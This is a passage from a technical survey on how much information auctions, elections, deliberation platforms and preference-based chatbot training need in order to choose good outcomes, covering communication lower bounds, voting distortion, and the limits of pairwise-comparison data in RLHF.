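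| Preferences | Any number of people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| General | On the order of 1/√L | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS | 63% | 75% |
| Submodular | Between 63% and 82% | Between 75% and 94% |
| Gross substitutes | 100% | 100% |

Most of the figures for any number of people come from a summary in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025). The upper limits for submodular valuations come from *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012). Ezra, Feldman and colleagues proved the limit for two people with subadditive valuations in *Complement-Free Couples Must Communicate* (2018). Two such people can guarantee half the best total without communicating, by giving everything to the winner of a coin toss. Doing noticeably better takes exponentially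 many bits.

Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make the best allocation easy to find. In Nisan and Segal's hard case for 20 items, bundles of fewer than ten items are worth 0.1 per item, larger bundles are worth 1, and each bundle of exactly ten is worth either 0.95 or 1. The only private information is which ten-item bundles are worth 1 rather than 0.95, yet guaranteeing more than 97.5% of the best total value takes at least 184,755 bits. But two people can guarantee half of the best total with just 40 numbers if, for each item in turn, they both announce how much it would add to their bundle and give it to whoever gains more.

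Approximation reduces communication most when the items are identical. Finding the exact optimum for L identical items can require communicating L numbers, one for each possible quantity. But suppose two people share a million identical items and each values the whole lot at 1. Each can report how many items they need to reach a value of 0.01, 0.02 and so on. These reports take about 4,000 bits in all and are enough to find a division within 2% of the best total value.

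Even people with very simple preferences can make an auction harder. Qiu and colleagues add bidders who each want only one particular bundle, a preference they can state in a few bits. This lowers the best guarantee from a half to a third for subadditive valuations, and from 63% to 50% for XOS valuations.

In one hard case for XOS valuations, the items form a grid. Each XOS bidder wants items from one row and would accept those in any of a huge number of small sets of columns. Each simple bidder wants one whole column. If the same small set of columns suits every XOS bidder, the total value nearly doubles when the XOS bidders get those columns and the simple bidders get the rest. Finding that set takes exponentially many bits.

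### Choosing without learning

In the mirrored family, choosing well for two people takes about as many bits as learning everything about one of them. For other preferences, choosing well can take far fewer questions than learning them exactly. Blum and colleagues describe people who are satisfied with any bundle of at least k items, except one secret bundle of exactly k. With 16 items, learning such a preference exactly can take at least 11,440 value queries, since the secret bundle could be almost any bundle of k items, but eight queries are enough to find the best split.

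The questioner first finds Alice's k by binary search and identifies two bundles of that size that satisfy her. They then ask whether Bob would be satisfied with the items left over if Alice gets the first bundle. If so, the search is over. If not, either Bob needs more items than Alice can spare, so no split satisfies both, or the leftover bundle is his secret exception. In either case, giving Alice the second bundle is the best choice.

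Choosing is also easy when people want only small bundles, even if they would accept very many of them. Suppose there are 100 items, and Alice and Bob each accept only certain bundles of at most four items, which they may value differently. There are about 3.9 million possible bundles of four. In the best split, Alice needs at most four particular items and Bob another four. If a fair coin flip decides who gets each item, all of these go to the right person with probability at least 1/256. Trying 770 such splits, with two value queries each, finds the best total with about 95% probability.

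The same kind of list can be very hard to work with when the bundles are large. In Blum and colleagues' hard case, 400 items form a 20-by-20 grid. Alice is satisfied with any complete row and Bob with any complete column. They can't both be satisfied, because every row crosses every column. We then toss a coin for each item and add the set of all heads to Alice's acceptable bundles and the set of all tails to Bob's. Exactly one kind of split now satisfies both, in which Alice gets the heads and Bob gets the tails. If a value query asks about a bundle without a complete row, Alice says yes only if every missing item is a tail. At least one item is missing from each of the 20 rows, so the chance of a yes is at most one in a million. The questioner needs about half a million value queries on average.

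This obstacle comes from the form of the questions. Alice's list has only 21 acceptable bundles, and she could identify the set of heads in 400 bits if she could send any message. Her preferences are also easy to learn approximately, because a guess that omits the set of heads is wrong about very few bundles. But the choice depends on that set, so a model that predicts almost all of a person's answers may still not help find the best split.

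Dual valuations show when choosing an allocation must be as hard as learning preferences. Suppose a questioner has a partial list of bundles that Alice accepts, and imagines a second person, Bob, whose preferences are the dual of that list. If a split of the items satisfies both, Alice's share is a bundle she accepts but the list doesn't predict. The questioner removes the items she doesn't need from that bundle and adds the result to the list. If no split satisfies both, the list is complete. A fast method of finding splits for such pairs is therefore also a fast method of learning Alice's preferences, provided her list isn't too long.

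Sometimes the extra questions barely improve the allocation. In another of Blum and colleagues' examples, 20 items have known values that start at 1 and double each time, and each person values one secret bundle at an extra 0.5. Finding the best split can take about a million value queries, but it raises the total value by less than one part in a million.

### What demand queries add

A demand query can replace many value queries because the person compares all the bundles at the stated prices before answering. Suppose Alice's valuation is additive and Bob's is unrestricted. The questioner asks Alice for her value of each item, then offers the items to Bob at those prices. The price of any bundle equals the value Alice loses if Bob takes it, so the bundle Bob most wants to buy also gives the greatest combined value. With 20 items this takes 21 queries, although Bob may have unrelated values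 for about a million bundles.

According to *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), polynomially many demand queries can always simulate a value query. But for many natural kinds of valuation, value queries cannot efficiently simulate a demand query, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently.

Demand queries also explain why gross substitutes are easy. The auctioneer posts one price per item and raises the price of anything that more than one person wants. Since nobody drops an item when other prices rise, the process ends with bundles that don't overlap and whose total value is very close to the best possible. Halving the price increment doubles the number of steps. Nisan and Segal give a faster method, based on linear programming, that needs only a limited number of extra steps each time the permitted error is halved.

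An answer to a demand query only names a bundle, which takes L bits. With 20 items, each answer takes 20 bits, so the bound of 184,756 bits means that two people may have to answer at least 9,238 demand queries. In the grid with coin tosses, the set of heads contains about half of all the items, so at almost any prices some complete row is cheaper, and Alice asks for that row instead of the heads. Blum and colleagues' bound for this case is about 25,000 queries, even if the questioner can use both demand and value queries.

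### One round or several

These savings often depend on adaptive questioning. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) treats adaptivity as the difference between Hayek's two systems, central planning and the market. In its model of central planning, everyone sends the planner one report at the same time, whereas a market lets people respond to each other over several rounds.

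Suppose 100 people each need one item. They all like the same ten popular items, and each person also likes one special item that nobody else wants, but nobody knows in advance which of their items are in demand. If everyone reports one item they like, chosen at random, about nine people name their special item and the rest name popular ones, so only about 19 people get something. In a second round, the others see that the popular items are taken, so they all name their special items.

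With n people and short messages, one round can result in serving only about 1/√n of the maximum number of people. Dobzinski and colleagues show that a number of rounds proportional to log n is enough to come within any fixed percentage of the maximum, with each person sending only about log n bits per round.

*Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) determines how many rounds are needed to serve a constant fraction of the largest possible number of people when the questioner can make roughly n demand queries per round. Randomised methods need on the order of log n / log log n rounds, and deterministic methods need about √n, up to logarithmic factors. For a million people, ignoring constants, that is about five rounds for randomised methods and a thousand for deterministic ones. Earlier lower bounds left open the possibility that about n^(1/3)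 rounds, or a hundred in this example, would be enough for deterministic methods.

For bundles, allowing only one round can do even more harm. With several rounds and polynomially many bits, people with subadditive valuations can secure half the best total. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that one round with the same amount of communication can't guarantee more than a share of about 1/L^(1/4), which shrinks towards zero as items are added. In *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, Assadi (2017) shows that guaranteeing any constant share requires on the order of log L / log log L rounds. In Assadi's hard cases, each person faces exponentially many smaller problems, only one of which matters. The first round reveals little beyond which one matters, and that problem has the same structure.

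Even for gross substitutes, finding the best allocation is harder in a single round. In *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, Qiu (2026) considers two people for whom each extra item adds either 0 or 1, with diminishing returns. With polynomially many bits, several rounds are enough to find the best allocation, but one round can't guarantee more than 15/16 of the best total. Qiu's one-round method guarantees about 77%.

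Interaction also lets people manipulate each other. If Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own, he can threaten to behave badly unless she gives a particular answer. Suppose an auction must make honesty Alice's best policy whatever Bob does. Qiu proves that deterministic auctions of this kind, under standard rules on payments, can't guarantee any constant share of the best total with polynomially many bits, even for gross substitutes. To protect Alice from threats, the auction must give up much of its ability to adapt. The proven loss grows slowly with the number of items and, ignoring constants, is a factor of about five for a million items. If honesty only has to be best when everyone else follows the rules, the auction can use suitable payments to find the exact optimum with polynomially many bits.

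### Do people have preferences like these?

The price theorem applies to shared decisions as well as to dividing goods. Suppose two people share an AI assistant with 20 yes-or-no settings, which gives 2^20 combinations. If each person may like or dislike any combination, whatever they think of the others, then by Nisan and Segal's general bound, finding the best one can take 1,048,575 bits.

People probably don't have a million unrelated opinions about an assistant's settings. If Alice can describe her preferences in D bits, in a language that Bob understands, she can send him the description and he can reply with the best choice. They then need at most D bits plus the length of the reply. The lower bound of 184,756 bits therefore can't apply to people whose preferences can be described on one page.

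Preferences are much simpler if only a few items interact at a time. If there are 20 items and a bundle's value depends only on single items and pairs, 210 value queries reveal the whole valuation. If any three items can also interact, it takes 1,350. Blum and colleagues cite several such families of valuations that a questioner can learn with polynomially many value queries. As with single-peaked preferences, these lower counts depend on the assumption being true.

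A short description is also useful only if the person can give it. Someone may be able to judge any option without being able to explain what they are looking for. The grid example shows that 21 acceptable bundles can then require half a million questions. But that example is artificial too, because it requires Alice to have a strong and arbitrary attachment to one set of about 200 items.

Nisan and Segal also construct probability distributions of valuations for which achieving 99.5% of the best expected total takes exponentially many bits on average, even though the two people's valuations are independent. They do not claim that these distributions are realistic. They compare their result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out a voting rule that works well for all possible preferences and led researchers to study rules for particular kinds of preferences. Nisan and Segal think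 anyone who proposes an auction should specify the preferences for which it works well.

Language models can use what people's preferences have in common. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) let bidders describe what they want in ordinary language to a model that acts on their behalf. In their test environment, the best design reached approximately efficient allocations with a fifth of the queries that a classical learning method needed. Nisan and Segal's bound also covers messages in ordinary language, so arbitrary preferences can still require exponentially many bits even with such a model.

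## How much must voters say before a good option can be chosen?

In an election everyone gets the same option, so there are only m possible outcomes, one for each candidate, and describing one voter's preferences is manageable. With eight candidates, naming a favourite takes 3 bits and giving a full ranking takes about 15, because there are 8! = 40,320 rankings. With 1,000 candidates, a favourite takes about 10 bits and a full ranking about 8,500. How much of this voters need to send depends on whether the organiser wants the winner under a particular rule or just a good option.

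### Finding the winner under a fixed rule

In 2005, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how many bits voters must send under most common voting rules, but they left a gap for instant-runoff voting. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) closed that gap. The last column of the table ignores constant factors.

| Rule | Bits per voter grow like | With 1,000 candidates |
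|---|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with a runoff | log m | 10 |
| Instant-runoff | (log m)² | 100 |
| Voting trees | m | 1,000 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | m log m | 10,000 |

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first choices. A voting tree is a knockout contest in which a majority vote decides each match, so with m candidates each voter sends one bit for each of the m − 1 matches. Borda gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so almost any detail of a ranking can affect the result, and in the worst case voters must send their entire rankings.

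Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Conitzer and Sandholm's protocol asks every voter for a favourite, then after each elimination asks only the eliminated candidate's supporters for their next choice. With eight candidates, at most 1/8 of the voters support the first to be eliminated, at most 1/7 the second, and so on down to 1/3. These fractions add up to about 1.2 extra answers per voter. Each answer takes three bits, so the protocol needs at most 6.7 bits per voter, less than half of what a full ranking takes. With m candidates, the bound is about log m answers per voter, of log m bits each.

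To prove that no protocol does much better, de Panafieu and colleagues use a fooling set, as in the example of Alice's and Bob's films. Their smallest case has six voters and three candidates, A, B and C, and ties eliminate the candidate later in the alphabet. Two voters rank A > C > B, two rank B > C > A, one ranks C > A > B and one ranks C > B > A. Each candidate is the first choice of two voters, so the tie eliminates C. One of C's votes then goes to A and the other to B, leaving them tied at three, so B is eliminated and A wins.

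There are 180 ways to assign the same six rankings to the voters, and A wins under all of them. But if some voters take their rankings from one assignment and the rest from another, the winner can change. For example, if one of the two voters with B > C > A takes C > A > B from another assignment while everyone else keeps their ranking, B has only one first choice and is eliminated, and C wins with four votes. Every pair of assignments has some mixture that changes the winner, so each assignment needs its own sequence of messages, and the six voters must send at least eight bits in total. With more candidates, the same construction gives a bound proportional to n(log m)² for n voters.

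Voters need to communicate less when their preferences are single-peaked. When a candidate is eliminated, a supporter's next choice must be the nearest remaining candidate on the left or on the right, so one bit identifies it. With eight candidates, this takes at most about 4.2 bits per voter, and with m candidates, the number of bits per voter falls to the order of log m. De Panafieu and colleagues think the protocol suits small elections better than national ones, because voters have to stay online or come back when prompted.

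### What makes an option good

A rule that needs more bits doesn't necessarily choose better. To compare rules by their results, researchers usually assume that each voter divides one unit of value among the options, and they judge an option by its total value across voters. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest total value of any option to the total value of the option the rule chooses.

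A voting rule that receives only rankings may choose an option with only a third of the best total value. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example in which 50 of 100 people prefer A to B and the other 50 prefer B to A. Suppose the rule chooses A. A's supporters may hardly care and value each option at about 1/2, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. A is then worth about 25 in total and B about 75. If the rule chooses B instead, the same gap arises when B's supporters are the ones who hardly care.

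Distortion gets much worse with more options. With n voters and m options, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, each of whom values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option can be worth more than n, so the distortion is at most m², or a million for 1,000 options.

A deterministic rule that reads full rankings can improve on this only by a constant factor. Suppose 998 of 1,000 options share the first places equally, and each of the other two is the second choice of half the voters. If the rule picks one of the 998, its few supporters may value all 1,000 options equally, while one of the two second choices may be worth 1/2 to almost half the electorate. The best option's total value is then about 250,000 times the winner's. If the rule picks one of the two second choices, that option may be worth nothing to anyone. A rule that draws lots doesn't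 have to commit to one option that may be bad, and the best such rule has a distortion on the order of √m, or about 32 for 1,000 options.

### Bits per voter against distortion

Rankings are an inefficient way to elicit preferences, because knowing roughly how much voters care is more useful than knowing the exact order of options they hardly care about. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues treated the ballot as something to design. On one of their ballots, each voter lists some favourite options and gives a rough value for each. With m options, this ballot achieves constant distortion using on the order of m log log m bits per voter, fewer than the m log m bits of a ranking.

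For a given distortion d, the same kind of ballot needs about m/d bits per voter. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff) proves that no ballot fixed in advance does better, and that about m/d³ bits are necessary and sufficient if the organiser draws the question at random. Both results ignore logarithmic factors. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 5, the formulas give 200 bits for a fixed ballot and 8 bits for a random one.

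The 8 leaves out a logarithmic factor, though, so it is not a practical estimate. The method behind it uses on the order of (m/d³) log³ m bits, and log³ m is about 1,000 here, which raises the figure to 8,000. Ignoring constants, a fixed ballot with the same distortion d needs m/d bits, so this method needs fewer only when d is above about 30.

The lower bound for fixed ballots comes from the disjointness problem with several parties. In an example with ten groups of voters, each group wants 100 of the 1,000 options and values each of those at 0.01. If no two groups share an option, every option has the same total value. If eight groups share one, that option is worth eight times as much as an option only one group wants. A rule with a distortion of 5 must then pick an option that at least two groups want, which the groups can confirm with one bit each. The groups can therefore use the rule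 to decide whether their lists overlap substantially. Mandal and colleagues show that deciding this takes on the order of m bits in total. There are on the order of d groups, and everyone in a group sends the same message, so each voter must send on the order of m/d bits.

In the randomised method, the organiser announces random weights, and voters use them to report weighted sums of their values. Adding up the reports gives the same weighted sums for the whole electorate. The organiser can use these sums to draw options with probability proportional to the square of their total value. This favours good options and does not require the organiser to learn any individual's values.

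These bounds assume that every voter answers the same question. Mandal and colleagues defend this as normal practice in elections, but in a large population the bounds depend heavily on it. Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia had already shown that constant distortion takes only log m bits per voter, where m is the number of options, if different voters may answer different questions. For example, someone who values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 could vote for A with probability 0.6 and for B otherwise. With enough voters, the vote shares come close to the average values, and each vote takes only ten bits even with 1,000 options.

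### A few numbers on top of a ranking

Another way to learn how much people care is to collect rankings and then ask each voter how much a few of the options are worth to them. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) introduced this approach. One of its methods starts with the value of a voter's favourite, then uses binary search to find the lowest-ranked option that is still worth at least a given fraction of that value. This method can reduce the distortion to a constant with on the order of log² m questions per voter.

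Far fewer questions still help a great deal. *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, shows that with m options, λ value queries per voter reduce the distortion to the order of m^(1/λ). This is the best possible for any fixed λ when there are at least about as many voters as options. Ignoring constants, the distortion for 1,000 options is 1,000 with one question, about 32 with two and 10 with three. The result doesn't assume that every voter's values add up to the same total. Without that assumption, rankings alone give no guarantee.

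The method first asks each voter how much they value their favourite option. It weights voters by their answers and uses those weights to choose questions about a smaller set of options that represents the voters well, meaning that no group with a large total weight prefers the same outside option to everything in the set. Finally, it credits each option with the minimum value each voter must place on it, given the values that voter stated for options they ranked at or below it.

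*Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) examines whether worst-case analysis exaggerates the need for numbers. It draws every voter's value for every option independently from one distribution and finds that all voting rules based on rankings alone still have high distortion on average. If values are only 0 or 1, asking each voter for their value for one option comes close to the best average result.

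All this requires people to put accurate numbers on their preferences. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, considers this reasonable for software agents that vote on mainly economic questions, but much less so for people choosing between politicians. Rankings may be all we can elicit from such voters, so better guarantees would have to come from assumptions about how preferences arise.

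### When preferences come from distances

One such assumption is that voters and candidates are points in a space, such as a map or a range of political positions, and that voters prefer candidates closer to them. Distortion then compares total distances between voters and candidates, and a lower total is better.

Suppose a town can build a library at A or at B, one kilometre apart. Half the voters live at B, and the other half live midway between the two but very slightly closer to A, so the vote is tied. If the rule picks A, people travel 0.75 km on average, compared with 0.25 km for B. No deterministic rule based on rankings can therefore guarantee a distortion below 3, but some guarantee at most 3 for any number of candidates.

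Plurality Veto, which Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe introduced in 2022, is one of these. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate to reach zero wins. Each voter names two candidates, which takes about 20 bits when there are 1,000 candidates.

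Suppose Uma gives a point to her favourite location and Vera later removes it. The winner still had points then, so Vera lives at least as close to the winner as to Uma's favourite. Vera can reach Uma's favourite by way of the best location and then Uma's home. The last leg, from Uma's home to her favourite, is no longer than the distance from her home to the best location. Vera's distance to the winner is therefore at most her own distance to the best location plus twice Uma's. Each voter gives one point and removes one, so adding these bounds over all voters shows that the total distance to the winner is at most three times the minimum.

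The drawback is that the voters must act one after another. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, reduce the number of rounds by grouping voters who share a favourite and running small elections up a tree, in which the winners of neighbouring groups meet. Applied to 1,000 candidates, each of whom is somebody's favourite, their method gives these figures:

| Rounds | Distortion at most | Bits per voter, about |
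|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8,500 |
| 3 | 5 | 245 |
| 4 | 7 | 75 |
| About one per voter (plain Plurality Veto) | 3 | 20 |

With three rounds, each voter ranks at most 32 candidates twice, and with four rounds, at most ten candidates three times. Kempe proves that if all voters send b bits in a single round, using the same code, a deterministic rule choosing among m candidates has a distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. A distortion of 5 with 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least 333 bits per voter in one round, while 245 are enough in three.

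Chen and colleagues show that a deterministic protocol needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total from n voters to guarantee a distortion of at most α, even with two candidates and any number of rounds. For 900 voters and a distortion of 5, that is 300 bits. With fewer, the adversary can push the distortion above 5 by placing everyone who has revealed nothing at the losing candidate's position and everyone else almost exactly halfway between the two candidates.

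Randomness removes even this requirement. Electing the favourite of one randomly chosen voter has an expected distortion below 3, and only that voter has to say anything. With everyone's full ranking, the best achievable expected distortion is between about 2.11 and 2.14, so collecting the rankings reduces the worst-case expected distortion by less than a third.

Even when its expected total distance from voters is low, the rule can sometimes choose a very bad option. If 99% of voters live at A and 1% at B, it chooses B one time in a hundred, and the total distance is then 99 times the minimum. *Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) studies a rule that asks k random voters for their favourites and then lets everyone vote on those. In a large electorate, the probability that the winner's total distance is more than c times the minimum is at most (11/c)^k for any c above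 11. With ten nominations, the probability that it is more than 22 times the minimum is below one in a thousand.

### One comparison per person, or two

A bound that grows with m is useless when there are far too many options for anyone to rank, such as all the ways a chatbot could answer a question. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) assume that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights and features that are non-negative and add up to 1. The distortion from full rankings then depends only on the number of features. It grows as the square root of that number for randomised rules, and at a rate between its square and its cube for deterministic ones. With 100 features, ignoring constants, the distortion is 10 for a randomised rule and at least 10,000 for a deterministic one.

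Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find an option with nearly the highest average utility, if the organiser can choose the questions and keep drawing new people from a large population. Each answer shows only which way a person leans along one randomly chosen direction. But averaged over many random directions, the answers point towards the person's weights, and averaged over many people, towards the population's average weights. Since utilities are weighted sums, the average weights determine which option has the highest average utility. The number of people needed grows polynomially with the number of features and with the required accuracy.

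One comparison per person can't show how unequally an option would treat people, however many people answer. Suppose that in one town half the residents want long answers from a chatbot and half want short ones, but nobody cares about tone. In another town, half want a formal tone and half an informal one, but nobody cares about length. Both towns would split evenly between a long formal answer and a short informal one, and between a long informal answer and a short formal one. Yet a long answer would please half of the first town and displease the other half, while nobody in the second town would care about its length.

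Asking each person both questions distinguishes the two towns, because people in the first choose either the long answer both times or the short answer both times, while everyone in the second chooses one of each. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and so any measure of inequality. A single question also works if it shows whether the person's preference is strong. The organiser must be able to construct a comparison in any direction and must record which answers came from the same person. Datasets for training chatbots typically don't record which annotator gave which answer, so that link is lost even when the same people answered many questions.

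### When each person sees only a few statements

On online deliberation platforms such as Polis, participants write short statements and vote on some of each other's. The organiser wants to select a few statements that together represent everyone, but usually has no list of features with which to predict votes on the other statements from a vote on one.

A common minimum standard is justified representation. If the organiser selects k statements, then any group of at least 1/k of the participants who all agree with some statement must include at least one person who agrees with a selected statement. Asking each participant about only one statement can't guarantee even this. Suppose the organiser selects two of three statements, and half the participants agree with each. Two of the statements have exactly the same supporters, and the other half of the participants agrees with the third. If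 the organiser selects the two with the same supporters, the other half agrees with neither selected statement. The totals are the same whichever two overlap, so the organiser needs to see how the same people voted on more than one statement.

Collecting joint votes takes many participants if the platform assigns statements at random. With 100 statements and five votes per participant, an average of one participant in 495 votes on both statements in a given pair. Collecting 400 joint votes on every pair, enough to estimate a share to within about five percentage points, therefore takes about 198,000 participants. Collecting 400 on every set of three statements takes about 6.5 million.

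An adaptive platform can concentrate on the combinations that matter. It first collects 400 votes on each statement, which takes 8,000 participants, and selects the most popular one. Later participants all see that statement and four others, so another 9,900 are enough to find which statement has the most support among people who rejected the first. With two statements selected, about 13,100 more participants are enough to find a third, bringing the total to about 31,000.

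Apart from sampling error, this procedure achieves justified representation. If a group of 1/k of the participants agreed on a statement but still had no representation at the end, the platform could have selected that statement at any step. Each of the k selected statements must then have represented at least that many participants who were previously unrepresented. Together, the k statements would represent every participant, so no such group can exist. The procedure assumes that late arrivals resemble early ones, which is doubtful if a campaign sends its supporters to the platform halfway through.

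Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023) prove in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that methods that decide in advance which statements each participant sees need an impractical amount of information. Their adaptive method shows new participants the statements that look promising based on earlier votes, and it guarantees fair representation even if each participant votes on only a small fraction of the statements.

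The best statement may be one that nobody has written. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds generative queries to discriminative ones. A discriminative query asks how much a given person would agree with a given statement. A generative query asks for a new statement that a chosen number of people in a group would support as strongly as possible.

To select five statements for 100 people, the method requests a statement that appeals strongly to a group of 20 of them, asks all 100 how much they agree with it, and assigns it to the 20 who agree most. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then the remaining 60, until everyone has a statement. This takes five generative queries and 280 discriminative ones, no matter how many statements are possible.

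Suppose 20 people would all have rated some other statement at least 4 out of 5, but each rated their assigned statement below 4. When the method assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still in the group, so the generative query must have produced a statement that at least 20 people rated 4 or higher. The method assigned that statement to the 20 people who liked it most, so the first person must have rated it at least 4, which contradicts the assumption.

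As with demand queries in auctions, the count is low because answering a single generative query involves searching an enormous number of options. In practice, a language model writes the statements and predicts people's agreement from their earlier survey answers. The guarantee holds exactly only if the model finds the best statement and predicts agreement correctly. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow.

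## Which errors remain however many comparisons are collected?

More comparisons average out random mistakes, but other errors can be as large after a million answers as after a thousand. A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. People may also make the same mistake every time on certain questions. An observer who doesn't know what mistakes people make can't tell from their behaviour what they want.

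### Equal votes, unequal stakes

Suppose a developer must choose one style of answer, A or B, for all of a chatbot's users. Each user's utility for a style lies between 0 and 1. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility gap multiplied by β = 5, where a higher β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. In one population, 20% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, so they choose A 99.3% of the time. The other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Their preference is weak, so they still choose A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins half of the comparisons, but its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for B.

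Another population could have A and B swapped, so that B is 2.5 times as good as A. Its comparisons would also split evenly. If each user answers one question, the developer can't tell which population the users belong to, even with infinitely many answers.

The information disappears because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap between two options grows. A gap of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the better option 12 percentage points above an even split, while a gap of 1 raises it 49 points. People with ten times as much at stake therefore have only about four times as much influence on the totals, so a group about four times as large with weak opposing preferences cancels them out.

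Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) turn this kind of example into a general bound in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their version has many options, one of which corresponds to A. Users split evenly on every pair, so a procedure can only guess which option is best, and with 100 options it is right 1% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion (the best possible average utility divided by the average utility achieved) below β/2 × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) for every number of options. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the same bound holds when the questioner chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

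This is consistent with the result of Ge, Halpern and colleagues that one comparison per person can be enough, because their method has to treat everyone's feature weights as equally large overall. That rules out a minority who care ten times as much as everyone else.

Asking each user several questions could help, because someone who chooses A ten times out of ten probably belongs to the minority that loves it. But the usual training methods don't use this information. Gölz and colleagues show that their bound still applies to any rule that gives an option at most an equal share of the probability when that option loses to every other option head to head.

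### Why the training method matters

Training from human feedback usually fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers. The best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all options appear equally often, the option with the most wins therefore gets the highest score. The Borda rule, which also counts wins over rivals, picks the same option.

Suppose 60% of users rank A > B > C and 40% rank B > C > A. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the reward model scores B higher, although most users prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that rewarding broadly acceptable options in this way helps explain why some chatbots feel like a "safe average". Whether B is a good compromise depends on how much A's supporters like B, which the comparisons don't measure.

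An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. In the example, it picks A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion exactly matches the lower bound, while Borda's is higher. The table gives their bounds for unlimited comparisons.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (Nash learning achieves it) | Upper bound for Borda |
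|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large β, Borda's true figure is between about β and β²/4. The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because we can then infer less from their answers about how much they care.

These figures apply when training can move the model to any answer. In practice, developers penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour, and the standard method can then do far worse. Suppose β = 10 and the original model almost never gives answer C, so training can only shift it between A and B, but nearly all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two. Out of 10,000 users, two value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The remaining 9,998 value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the two users who prefer it, and A beats C about 2.2 times.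 The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. In such cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps the guarantee in the table.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this failure to a mismatch between how often answers appear in the comparisons and how often the original model gives them. A version of the standard method that caps extreme rewards has, in a representative case, distortion on the order of βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. If people compare the original model's own answers, the distortion is O(β), which is the best possible up to a constant. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential loss, but not the loss in the table's third column, by choosing suitable answers to compare.

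Part of that loss comes from giving everyone the same answer. If account settings identify the 20% who love A, the chatbot can give them A and everyone else B, which raises average utility from 0.2 to 0.28. Brodkey and colleagues present a method that learns from one comparison per user and achieves the optimal bound in every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite that the model can give them, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

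### When one judge's questions differ in importance

Comparisons don't record how strongly a judge prefers one answer to another, so they can lead to the wrong choice of model even with a single judge who never makes a mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models that answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 to the judge. Model B answers the other two in a better style, which is worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 overall. Another judge might make the same three choices but care mostly about style, so that B is the better model for them. A training method that uses only the choices must pick the same model for both judges, so it picks the worse model for one of them.

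A model that can't tell all questions apart has to use one strategy for many of them, so it can't give the best answer to every question and must trade off performance on some against performance on others. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) compares this choice to an election in which the questions are voters and the strategies are candidates. It shows that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable average utility can exceed the trained model's by a factor on the order of √m, where m is the number of strategies.

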